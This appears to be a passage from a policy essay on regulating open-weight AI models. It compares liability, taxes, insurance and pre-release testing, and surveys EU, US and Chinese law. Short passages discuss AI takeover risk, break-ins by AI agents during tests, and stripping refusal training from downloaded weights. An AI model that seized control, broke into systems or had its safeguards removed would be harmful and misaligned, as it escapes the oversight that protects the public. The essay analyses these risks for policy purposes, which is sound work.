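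An openly released image generator clearly helps people who make fake sexual images more than it helps their victims. A victim can download the same generator but can't use it to remove a picture. Software that recognises fakes may help a social network remove them sooner, but a company can build that software without publishing a generator.

Fraud is a more mixed case. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it, and that open models can help build better filters. But Tse and colleagues warn that anyone running a model privately can remove the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text, voices or pictures.

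Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. Those tests can measure what a model can do, including after hostile fine-tuning. But the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast companies install updates and how soon a country could produce a vaccine, which the tests can't show.

### Lagging models and the danger of AI takeover

Some people who work on AI safety worry that a very capable AI could pursue goals of its own and take power from humans without any malicious user. Open weights seem to make this worse, because anyone can retrain a well-behaved model. Tse and colleagues nonetheless leave loss of control out of their list of risks, having found no substantial evidence that open release increases it. (Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes its own models' weights.)

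Alexander argues that any added risk would probably be limited because the best open models are, by his estimate, about six months behind the best closed ones. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, they would have those six months to warn of the danger, prepare for it and plan a response. He expects the defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

Alexander himself says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the argument's main condition is not met. The break-ins by closed models during 2026 support him. If the leading closed models turn out to be dangerous, a lag offers no protection, but then open models would not be the main source of danger.

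The lag also has to last, and people have to act on the warning it gives, since even a year's warning would be of little use otherwise. Alexander expects the lag to continue because it has held for several years, but some recent estimates put it closer to three or four months than six.

Alexander adds in a footnote that open AI is less frightening than its critics once feared because people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. That is already only partly true, since fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular task, though building a generally stronger model still takes computing power that few people have. But Willison mentions that Kimi K3 has designed a chip to run a small model built on K3's own architecture. If open models become good enough at AI research, a well-funded group could use one to build its successor, and the six-month lead might not last.

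## Liability, taxes and mandatory standards compared

An open release can help some people and endanger others, so a good legal rule would discourage only the releases that do more harm than good. A rule may be unnecessary if the people at risk can bargain with whoever endangers them. For example, if a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage to a neighbour and a $100 filter would prevent it, the neighbour can pay the factory to install one. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, uses a similar example and explains that such bargains often fail because victims may be too numerous to organise or may not know in advance who will injure them. Both problems affect people harmed by misused AI.

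Instead of relying on voluntary care, governments can make those responsible pay for harm after it happens, tax them for creating a risk, or require precautions in advance. Showing that voluntary care falls short does not settle which of these policies would work best.

### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; final version 1984) compares lawsuits with safety regulation. The better choice depends on whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

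Liability works well when companies know the most about the risks, because a company that must pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. AI developers know better than anyone how they trained their models, but they may know less about weapons than government specialists do, and a developer that publishes weights can't see what people do with them. Outside testers have also corrected developers' claims. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was worse at programming than Z.ai had said. Knowledge alone therefore doesn't clearly favor either liability or mandatory standards.

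Someone who causes harm with an AI model is more likely to escape a lawsuit if they run a downloaded copy privately. A hosted provider's logs can show who did what, but private use may leave no record that a victim could use to identify them.

Liability costs little to administer when accidents are rare, because nobody sues until someone is hurt. But lawsuits are expensive. Estimates cited by Shavell put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A regulator, by contrast, has to pay to examine models that may never hurt anyone. It could afford this for a small number of leading models, but not for the thousands of modified copies on Hugging Face.

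Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows these tests. Ordinary accidents fall mainly under liability, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment face direct regulation. AI misuse includes both kinds of harm, and the main difference between them is whether the liable party can pay for the damage.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

A hypothetical firm is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A $200 million safety measure would halve the risk and reduce the expected harm by $500 million. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so the measure reduces its own expected loss by only $5 million, and it won't buy it.

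Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay for the harm but can't collect the money. The type of liability makes a small difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require this measure, buying it frees the firm from all liability, which is worth $10 million to it. The firm would have to be worth $200 billion before it would buy the measure under negligence, and about $400 billion under strict liability.

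Strict liability is better than negligence at discouraging releases that do more harm than good. Even after the firm buys the measure, the expected harm is $500 million. If the release is worth a total of $300 million to everyone who benefits, society would be better off without it. Under negligence, a firm that buys the measure pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it has no reason to withhold the model. Strict liability would give it a reason by making it pay for that harm, but only if it had enough money to do so.

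Strict liability can also discourage publishers of free weights too much, because they would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. They might then withhold a model that was good for society overall. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that courts' mistakes also discourage useful innovation by making lawsuits unpredictable. The paper adds that when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, it may be worth finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards on that basis.

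### Making firms pay before a disaster

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to keep liability but change how courts calculate damages. Most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so his paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss, in smaller cases that come to court first. The company would then pay for the risk of a larger disaster while it still could.

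Suppose the invented firm's model also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident. Ordinary liability covers only $10 million of the $1 billion in expected harm from the disaster. A court could cover the other $990 million by adding $9.9 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. If the safety measure halves both risks, it saves the firm about $500 million in expected damages, so the firm buys it.

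The firm can only just afford those damages. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance, the court would have to add $99 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. Weil's proposal therefore works only if dangerous systems cause fairly frequent accidents that victims can trace. A pathogen made with a private model might come without any such warning.

A firm might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. A reply in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts that this is a potential problem and argues that punitive damages should therefore depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that a firm gains most from precautions that reduce both. A court would need good evidence of that correlation and an estimate of how likely the disaster was. American law would also have to change, since *Tort Law Can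 Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes American courts as requiring proof of negligence and tightly limiting punitive damages.

Insurance is another way to make a firm pay early, but few judgment-proof firms will buy enough voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, because $90,000 of it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If the law required the hypothetical firm to insure the full $1 trillion, buying the safety measure would cut its fair premium from $1 billion to $500 million. If the insurer can't check that the measure works, however, it will charge careful and careless firms the same, and compulsory cover will weaken their reasons to take care.

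No insurer could be relied on to pay $1 trillion. With $50 billion of cover, the safety measure would save the hypothetical firm only $30 million, including what it saves on its own exposure. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil would propose combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, and using punitive damages to address the uninsurable risk.

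A tax on expected harm avoids having to collect $1 trillion from anyone. The hypothetical firm would owe $1 billion without the safety measure and $500 million with it, and it could pay either amount. But officials would have to estimate the probability of disaster. If they estimated 0.01% when the true probability was 0.1%, the measure would reduce the tax by only $50 million and the firm would not buy it.

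The tax would also have to depend on the precautions a company takes. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, considers a tax on the amount of oil a tanker carries. The owner pays the same whether or not the crew is well trained, so the tax discourages shipping oil but gives no reason to ship it safely. Taxing AI companies on computing power or downloads would have the same defect. Shavell recommends imposing full liability and taxing only the expected harm for which nobody would sue. For example, if lawsuits covered a fifth of the harm, the tax would cover the other four-fifths.

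A mandatory standard, by contrast, lets regulators fine a firm for a missing precaution before any harm occurs. If the fine were $500 million and inspectors caught half of all violations, a firm that skipped the precaution would pay $250 million on average, more than the precaution costs.

| Rule | What the measure saves the firm | Does the firm buy it for $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | No |
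| Negligence | $10 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance, $50 billion | $30 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance, $1 trillion | $500 million, if an insurer could cover the full harm | Yes, if premiums reflect the measure |
| Tax on expected harm | $500 million | Yes, if the tax reflects the measure |
| Punitive damages | About $500 million | Yes, if the measure also prevents smaller accidents |
| $500 million fine, half of violations caught | $250 million | Yes |

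### Proving who caused the harm

A victim usually has to show that the defendant caused the loss. This is difficult with an open model, because a crime may involve the company that published the weights, the person who altered them, the site that hosted the copy and the criminal who used it.

The test of causation resembles the question of marginal risk. Shavell describes a surgeon who makes a careless mistake while operating on a patient who would have died anyway. The surgeon isn't liable, because the carelessness made no difference. A publisher can similarly argue that a criminal who used its model would otherwise have used another free one. If five equally capable models are available, all five publishers can make that argument, even though the crime might have been impossible if none of them had published.

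The strength of a victim's case also depends heavily on which precaution the publisher neglected. The case would be weaker if the publisher had done too little to train its model to refuse. In TamperBench, people with the weights could defeat strong refusals about as easily as weak ones, so better training would probably not have prevented the harm. The case would be stronger if the publisher had left hazardous biology in the training data, because filtering it out might have stopped the attack. Negligence law could therefore push publishers towards precautions that survive tampering, if courts can follow the technical evidence.

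Sometimes nobody knows which model a criminal used. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. If the criminal was equally likely to have used any of four models, no publisher passes that threshold and the victim gets nothing. With proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used, each publisher would pay a quarter of the loss, or $5 million if the loss was $20 million.

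Dividing damages can weaken each party's incentive to take precautions. If a publisher and a hosting site each pay half regardless of how careful they are, a precaution that prevents $1 million in harm saves the party taking it only $500,000. Shavell shows that the negligence rule can avoid this, because a party that is careless while everyone else is careful is liable for all the damages. In many AI cases, though, the criminal who uses the model is neither careful nor able to pay.

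Courts can also hold one party responsible for another's conduct, as they do with employers and their staff. This makes sense if the first party has some control over that conduct. A hosting site can delete a model advertised for making abuse images, so making it liable for ignoring a warning could prevent harm. A model's publisher has control only before release. A cloud company that rents out chips without knowing what they run often has no more control over their use than a homeowner has over a delivery driver on the way to the house, so making it liable would add legal costs and do little for safety.

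### Standards set before release

Mandatory standards range from publishing information to asking permission, and they differ in how much they rely on companies' own judgement:

- Disclosure makes a company publish its safety procedures, test results or incidents. Since customers care most about their own safety, it helps third parties mainly by giving courts, officials and journalists evidence.
- An audit brings in an outsider to check whether the company does what it claims. It can catch a filter that exists only on paper, but it can't show that an honest company's plan is good enough.
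- Pre-release testing looks for dangerous abilities. The law can require just the test, or also forbid release if the result is bad.
- Licensing forbids the activity without permission, which a regulator can refuse or withdraw. It gives the regulator the most control and does the most damage if the regulator is slow or wrong.

MacCarthy discusses the common objection that an open model may pass testing with its safeguards in place while criminals use a version without them. Regulators can answer this by requiring the kind of hostile retraining OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

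Each instrument would affect the people along the chain differently:

| Instrument | Closed provider | Publisher of weights | Modifier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Court reviews filters, monitoring and bans | Court reviews care before release | Reaches known firms, rarely anonymous uploaders | Needs a victim who can identify the culprit |
| Strict liability | Pays even if safeguards were good | Pays for traced misuse of any copy | Few could pay for a large harm | Few could pay for a large harm |
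| Punitive damages | Logs help link small accidents to large risks | Small accidents are hard to trace | Little effect on people without money | Little effect on people without money |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer can check safeguards over time | Insurer must price all future copies at release | Practical for firms only | Impractical |
| Tax on risk | Can change with use and safeguards | Officials must set it before they know the use | Hard to collect on free copies | Impractical |
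| Disclosure | Test results and incidents | Test results, including for altered versions | Changes made and any new tests | Little to disclose |
| Audits | Check safeguards in operation | Check training data and the release decision | Practical for firms only | Impractical |
| Pre-release testing | Tests model and filters together | Tests the worst version an attacker could make | Needed if changes add dangerous abilities | Does not apply |
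| Licensing | Regulator can suspend the service | Regulator can refuse publication but not undo it | Practical for firms only | Could limit access to dangerous hosted abilities |

Most of these instruments have little effect on individuals who modify or use the models. A rule for open models therefore has to impose many of its requirements before publication, while one identifiable company can still change or withhold the file.

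### Matching the remedy to the harm

The case for rules set in advance is strongest when the harm could exceed the company's worth, when victims would struggle to trace it, and when nobody can reverse the decision to release the model. A capable biology model with published weights meets all three conditions. The most advanced hacking models meet them fairly well, although software companies can repair some of the damage.

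Liability suits harm that is smaller, easier to trace and preventable in ways outsiders would find hard to specify. Grok's sexual images are one example, since X and xAI are identifiable companies that controlled the model. The break-ins by AI agents during tests are another. A regulator would struggle to list every way to set up a test wrongly, but a laboratory that must pay its victims has a reason to find the mistakes itself. Courts can also handle claims against a business that hosts an open model without filters, if a victim can identify the business.

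Neither liability nor a tax works well against fraud by people who run private copies of a model. Victims can't easily prove where the harm came from, which is also why Shavell suspects that a tax may do better than liability for air pollution. But officials can measure smoke at a chimney, and they have no equivalent way to measure scams written on a laptop.

Legal scholars disagree about which remedy should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem because it makes developers pay for the risks they create. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development with blasting and keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the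 law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took care.

Weil's comparison is persuasive for harms that a company can afford. For a $1 trillion disaster, it depends on punitive damages or insurance, which may fail in the cases that matter most. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators don't know enough to set perfect standards, and liability alone won't make companies take enough care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A company that was still liable for harm after passing every test would have a reason to fix dangers that the tests missed.

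### Objections to mandatory testing

Opponents of mandatory rules often warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks see this danger in closer scrutiny of open models, which could benefit closed laboratories. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) raises a related concern about leaving critical technology in a few companies' hands. The Cato Institute argues that blocking the development of competitive open models in the United States would weaken the country's AI industry, because people at home and abroad want them.

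Applying the same limits to open and closed models would remove the most obvious favouritism but not all of it. A closed provider could rely on good filters to pass, which the publisher of an equally capable open model could not do. Closed companies would benefit from that difference even if the risk fully justified it. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by basing the limits on published evidence and having someone other than the competing companies set them.

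There may also be too few qualified testers. Licensed private inspectors could help, and Bova and colleagues find that they balance safety against overregulation better than a government that inspects companies directly. But the researchers also ask whether new inspection firms would survive, or avoid a takeover by the AI companies they inspect. A flat payment per company inspected wouldn't improve quality, because a lazy inspector would earn as much as a good one while spending less.

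Testing has fixed costs that are hardest on small developers and universities. A $1 million test would cost a $10 billion firm 0.01% of its value but might use up an academic project's entire budget. Governments could pay for the tests or exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. A company that makes a harmless change to a tested model could rely on the original result. None of this helps a small group that trains a powerful model itself, but such a group could still cause great harm and would probably be unable to pay for the damage.

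Any exemption needs a threshold, and thresholds become outdated. A limit based on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but developers keep making more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a small model can be trained on a larger one's answers. A limit based on tested abilities would last longer but be less predictable, because a developer might not know whether the rule applied until it had paid for training. Regulators could use computing power to decide which models need a quick check, and fully test only those that do well on it.

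Open research would suffer if developers withheld models that scientists need. Much of this research could continue, since studies such as TamperBench relied mainly on small models. Lawmakers could also exempt non-commercial research that meets set conditions. The greatest loss would be in research on how the most capable models behave, because small models can't fully substitute for them. Giving vetted researchers access to the weights would preserve some of that work, though the vetting might exclude the independent researchers most likely to challenge a developer's claims.

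### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Some advocates of open models want to reward safe releases rather than only punish dangerous ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an exchange with American laboratories, which want to cooperate on security but fear breaking antitrust law. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security problems. The proposal would offer laboratories antitrust protection when they cooperate on safety and on preventing theft of their models. Those that accepted would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations.

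The Manhattan Institute argues that developers can't plan around occasional American releases and so turn to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also cites a 2025 government evaluation in which testers used common jailbreaks to make openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Training models to refuse more reliably would still do little to stop someone willing to remove that training.

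The exchange is sensibly designed to address externalities. Legal protection would reward laboratories for the benefits that a release brings to other people, and the evaluations would address the possible harm. But a laboratory could decline the offer, so the exchange would not bind the least careful developers, and it would have no power over foreign ones. A promised schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to approve the next model on time. The legal protection would need clear limits, or companies could use security meetings to discuss prices and release dates.

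The Manhattan Institute accepts that its conditions are hard to meet. A model would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property. It thinks a narrow range of models can meet all three. If the best free models gain more dangerous abilities, that range could disappear, because a model strong enough to compete with them might no longer be safe enough to publish.

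## What laws and bills require of open and closed models

In early December 2026, most laws on powerful AI models required developers to describe their safety work and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also required developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the dangers they found. None of the main laws banned open weights.

Several of these laws use computing power, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), to determine which models they cover. The European threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American laws use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

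| Regime | Who must comply | Main duties | Open weights | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone who supplies one in the EU | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Partial exemption | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No exemption | Same | Same |
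| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Safety plan, reports on models, incident reports | No exemption | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | No exemption | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
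| China's generative AI measures | Companies serving the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration, content rules | Cover public services, not publication alone | Warnings, suspension, penalties under other laws | In force since August 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Companies that volunteer | Government review of new models | Reportedly left out | None | Framework unpublished in October 2026 |

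### The European Union

The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe if they supply a model there. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task. Their providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that gives a model away is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or makes very large companies ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence includes the second restriction, so a developer can publish its weights and still not qualify for the exemption.

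The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through society. The law presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

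These duties are the same for open and closed models, but a publisher of weights has to fulfil them without relying on provider-side safeguards.

The computing threshold leaves out some well-known open models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and training runs rarely reach half that speed. The total was therefore probably below 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half the European threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of the American one.

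Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

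Hardly anyone who strips out safeguards will reach that level. O'Brien and colleagues spent about 17 hours on two chips trying to restore the biology knowledge they had filtered out of a model. Even at full speed, the chips could have done only about 10²⁰ operations in that time, and a third of 10²⁵ is more than 20,000 times as much. Retraining a larger model takes more computing, but still far less than a third of what its original training used. The rule sensibly spares small firms from paperwork over harmless changes, but it also exempts nearly everyone who uploads uncensored copies.

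The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from The National Law Review (2026), reports that amendments to the Act also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The systemic-risk rules would probably have missed many image generators, because they take much less computing to train than the largest language models. The same amendments postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

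### State laws in America

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a short report when they release a new model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must summarise its risk assessments in the reports. Developers must tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

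SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer lets others use, copy or modify it, so publishing weights requires the same report as launching a chatbot. But no official has to approve the release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026, before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

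Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, another California proposal, in 2025. In that version, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would give a developer a defence if someone sued over harm that a user had caused. This would reward developers for passing an inspection, but it could also weaken the threat of lawsuits in cases that inspectors miss. Certification was voluntary, so the least careful developers could skip it.

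The White House has opposed state rules even when Republicans propose them, as it did with Utah's HB 286. The bill used the 10²⁶ threshold and would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a state House committee without dissent. The administration then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session.

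### Voluntary testing in Washington

In early December, no federal law required American developers to have their models tested before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, outlined a voluntary programme in which companies could submit their newest models for government review. The programme's rules were still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders did not know which models the programme covered or who had access to the framework. His description of it as a "de facto" licensing system suggests that companies may not feel entirely free to refuse.

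The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. The programme is voluntary, so it could not have compelled Moonshot or DeepSeek to take part anyway. The government can also test a model that anyone can download without asking permission, and CAISI has published tests of several. But a test after release can't change the decision to release, so the exemption gives up review before release, when it would matter most for open weights.

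The administration's main argument against mandatory rules is that they would slow the industry and quickly go out of date. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that a "regulatory regime" would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it became law. He wanted a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government share information. His objection is strong against a law that lists particular tests, but weaker against one that sets a general duty and lets specialists update the methods.

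Cairncross also said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role". The administration had already called for encouraging open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Some officials nevertheless considered restricting them, according to The Straits Times, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a new body to oversee safety reviews. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would have a significant say in how the new body worked, which could bring in expertise the government lacks but would also give them influence over reviews that exist partly because they pay too little for harm to others.

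Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Every company that signed except Anthropic has published the weights of at least one model, but no Chinese developer signed.

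### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China to follow rules on training data and content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they do not clearly apply to just posting weights for download. Developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai also run public chatbots, which the measures do cover.

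The assessments focus heavily on political and social content. A model could pass them and still help someone attack a foreign company's network after a user had removed its refusals. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses the misuse of open-source models, but it is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

By 2026 some of the pressure to limit openness came from within the Chinese AI industry. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI goes further than the American laws because it sets a stricter threshold for open-weight models, while the American laws apply the same thresholds to open and closed models. But the framework is voluntary, and Chinese developers gain customers and influence abroad by publishing capable models.

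*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, planned a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks develop shared tests with Chinese counterparts. American politicians often cite competition with China as a reason to avoid safety rules, and Liccardo responds that the two countries' researchers should cooperate.

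### What the companies ask for

Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In his July statement, Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, arguing that the people likely to carry out attacks are seldom legitimate American businesses. A ban would protect Anthropic from competition, and attackers could still download the same models.

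Amodei also wrote that the Trump administration had moved towards mandatory testing in recent months. Eight days later, officials told companies that even the voluntary programme would exclude Chinese open-weight models.

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It had also signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply to models with dangerous abilities and exempt other open models.

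A national law may appeal to companies partly because it could replace state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that companies need one harmonised approach. His group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a few rules for the largest developers.

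### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as they grow.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Duties added at this level |
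|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; hire a yearly auditor; report risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

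The bill has no exemption for open weights. If a company offers a hosted model and later publishes its weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. This rule would suit a staged release like GLM-5.3's, because publishing the weights changes the risks even if the model itself stays the same.

The report has to appear before the release or at the same time. A developer could therefore publish its risk assessment and its weights together, leaving outsiders no chance to object beforehand. This matters less for a hosted model, since the developer can still add a filter after release. Requiring a fixed interval between the report and the publication of weights would address the problem better.

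The size limits also favour some publishers of free models. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending figures to reach a higher level. A well-funded laboratory that earned less than $50 million in three years would have only the basic duties, however much it spent on training. The bill counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory that belonged to a large technology group would not get this advantage.

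Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defends the limits as a way to focus on a "handful of companies". He argues that smaller firms should spend their time on new technology rather than unnecessary paperwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is reasonable for firms whose models can do little damage, but harm to strangers depends on what a model can do, and revenue is a poor measure of that.

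The computing threshold will also become too high as training becomes more efficient, and the bill lets officials raise it but not lower it.

### Foreign developers and modified copies

The bill applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and has no nationality test. A Chinese company that served American customers would probably meet that description. The company would also have to cross the computing threshold, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of the capacity behind its Kimi models. If those chips matched the H100 and ran at 40% of full speed, they would take almost five months to do 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold.

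An ordinary person who fine-tunes a downloaded model would probably not become a frontier developer. The definition refers to someone who has trained a model using that much computing power, and fine-tuning at home takes almost none. The wording is unclear, though, because a model's total includes both its original training and later changes, so a court might have to decide whose computing counts.

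The definition of catastrophic risk addresses part of the dispute over marginal risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers can ignore information that people could find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself an AI model. A company therefore cannot excuse dangerous answers by pointing to another company's earlier release. But the part about weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a publisher might argue that help from a free model is publicly available. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in that part, too, that AI models do not count as other sources.

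### Licensed verifiers

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private inspector licensed by the Commerce Department. The inspector could see internal records and would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The inspector could count benefits to the public as well as to the company, which is important for free models.

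The bill penalises inspectors that miss unsafe conduct, as did the scheme that worked best in Bova and colleagues' model. An inspector can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

Other provisions weaken that incentive. The developer chooses and pays its own inspector, so an inspector may worry about losing a client. The inspector would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe that it failed to foresee. Victims could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, since no small inspection firm could pay for a disaster, but it leaves the threat to the inspector's licence as the main incentive to be careful.

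The developer would have two weeks to explain how it would respond to the inspector's recommendations. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow them, but the Commerce Department would write rules on when developers must take corrective action. If the inspector found an imminent danger, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He likes that inspectors can change their methods as the technology changes, which directly addresses Cairncross's worry about obsolete rules.

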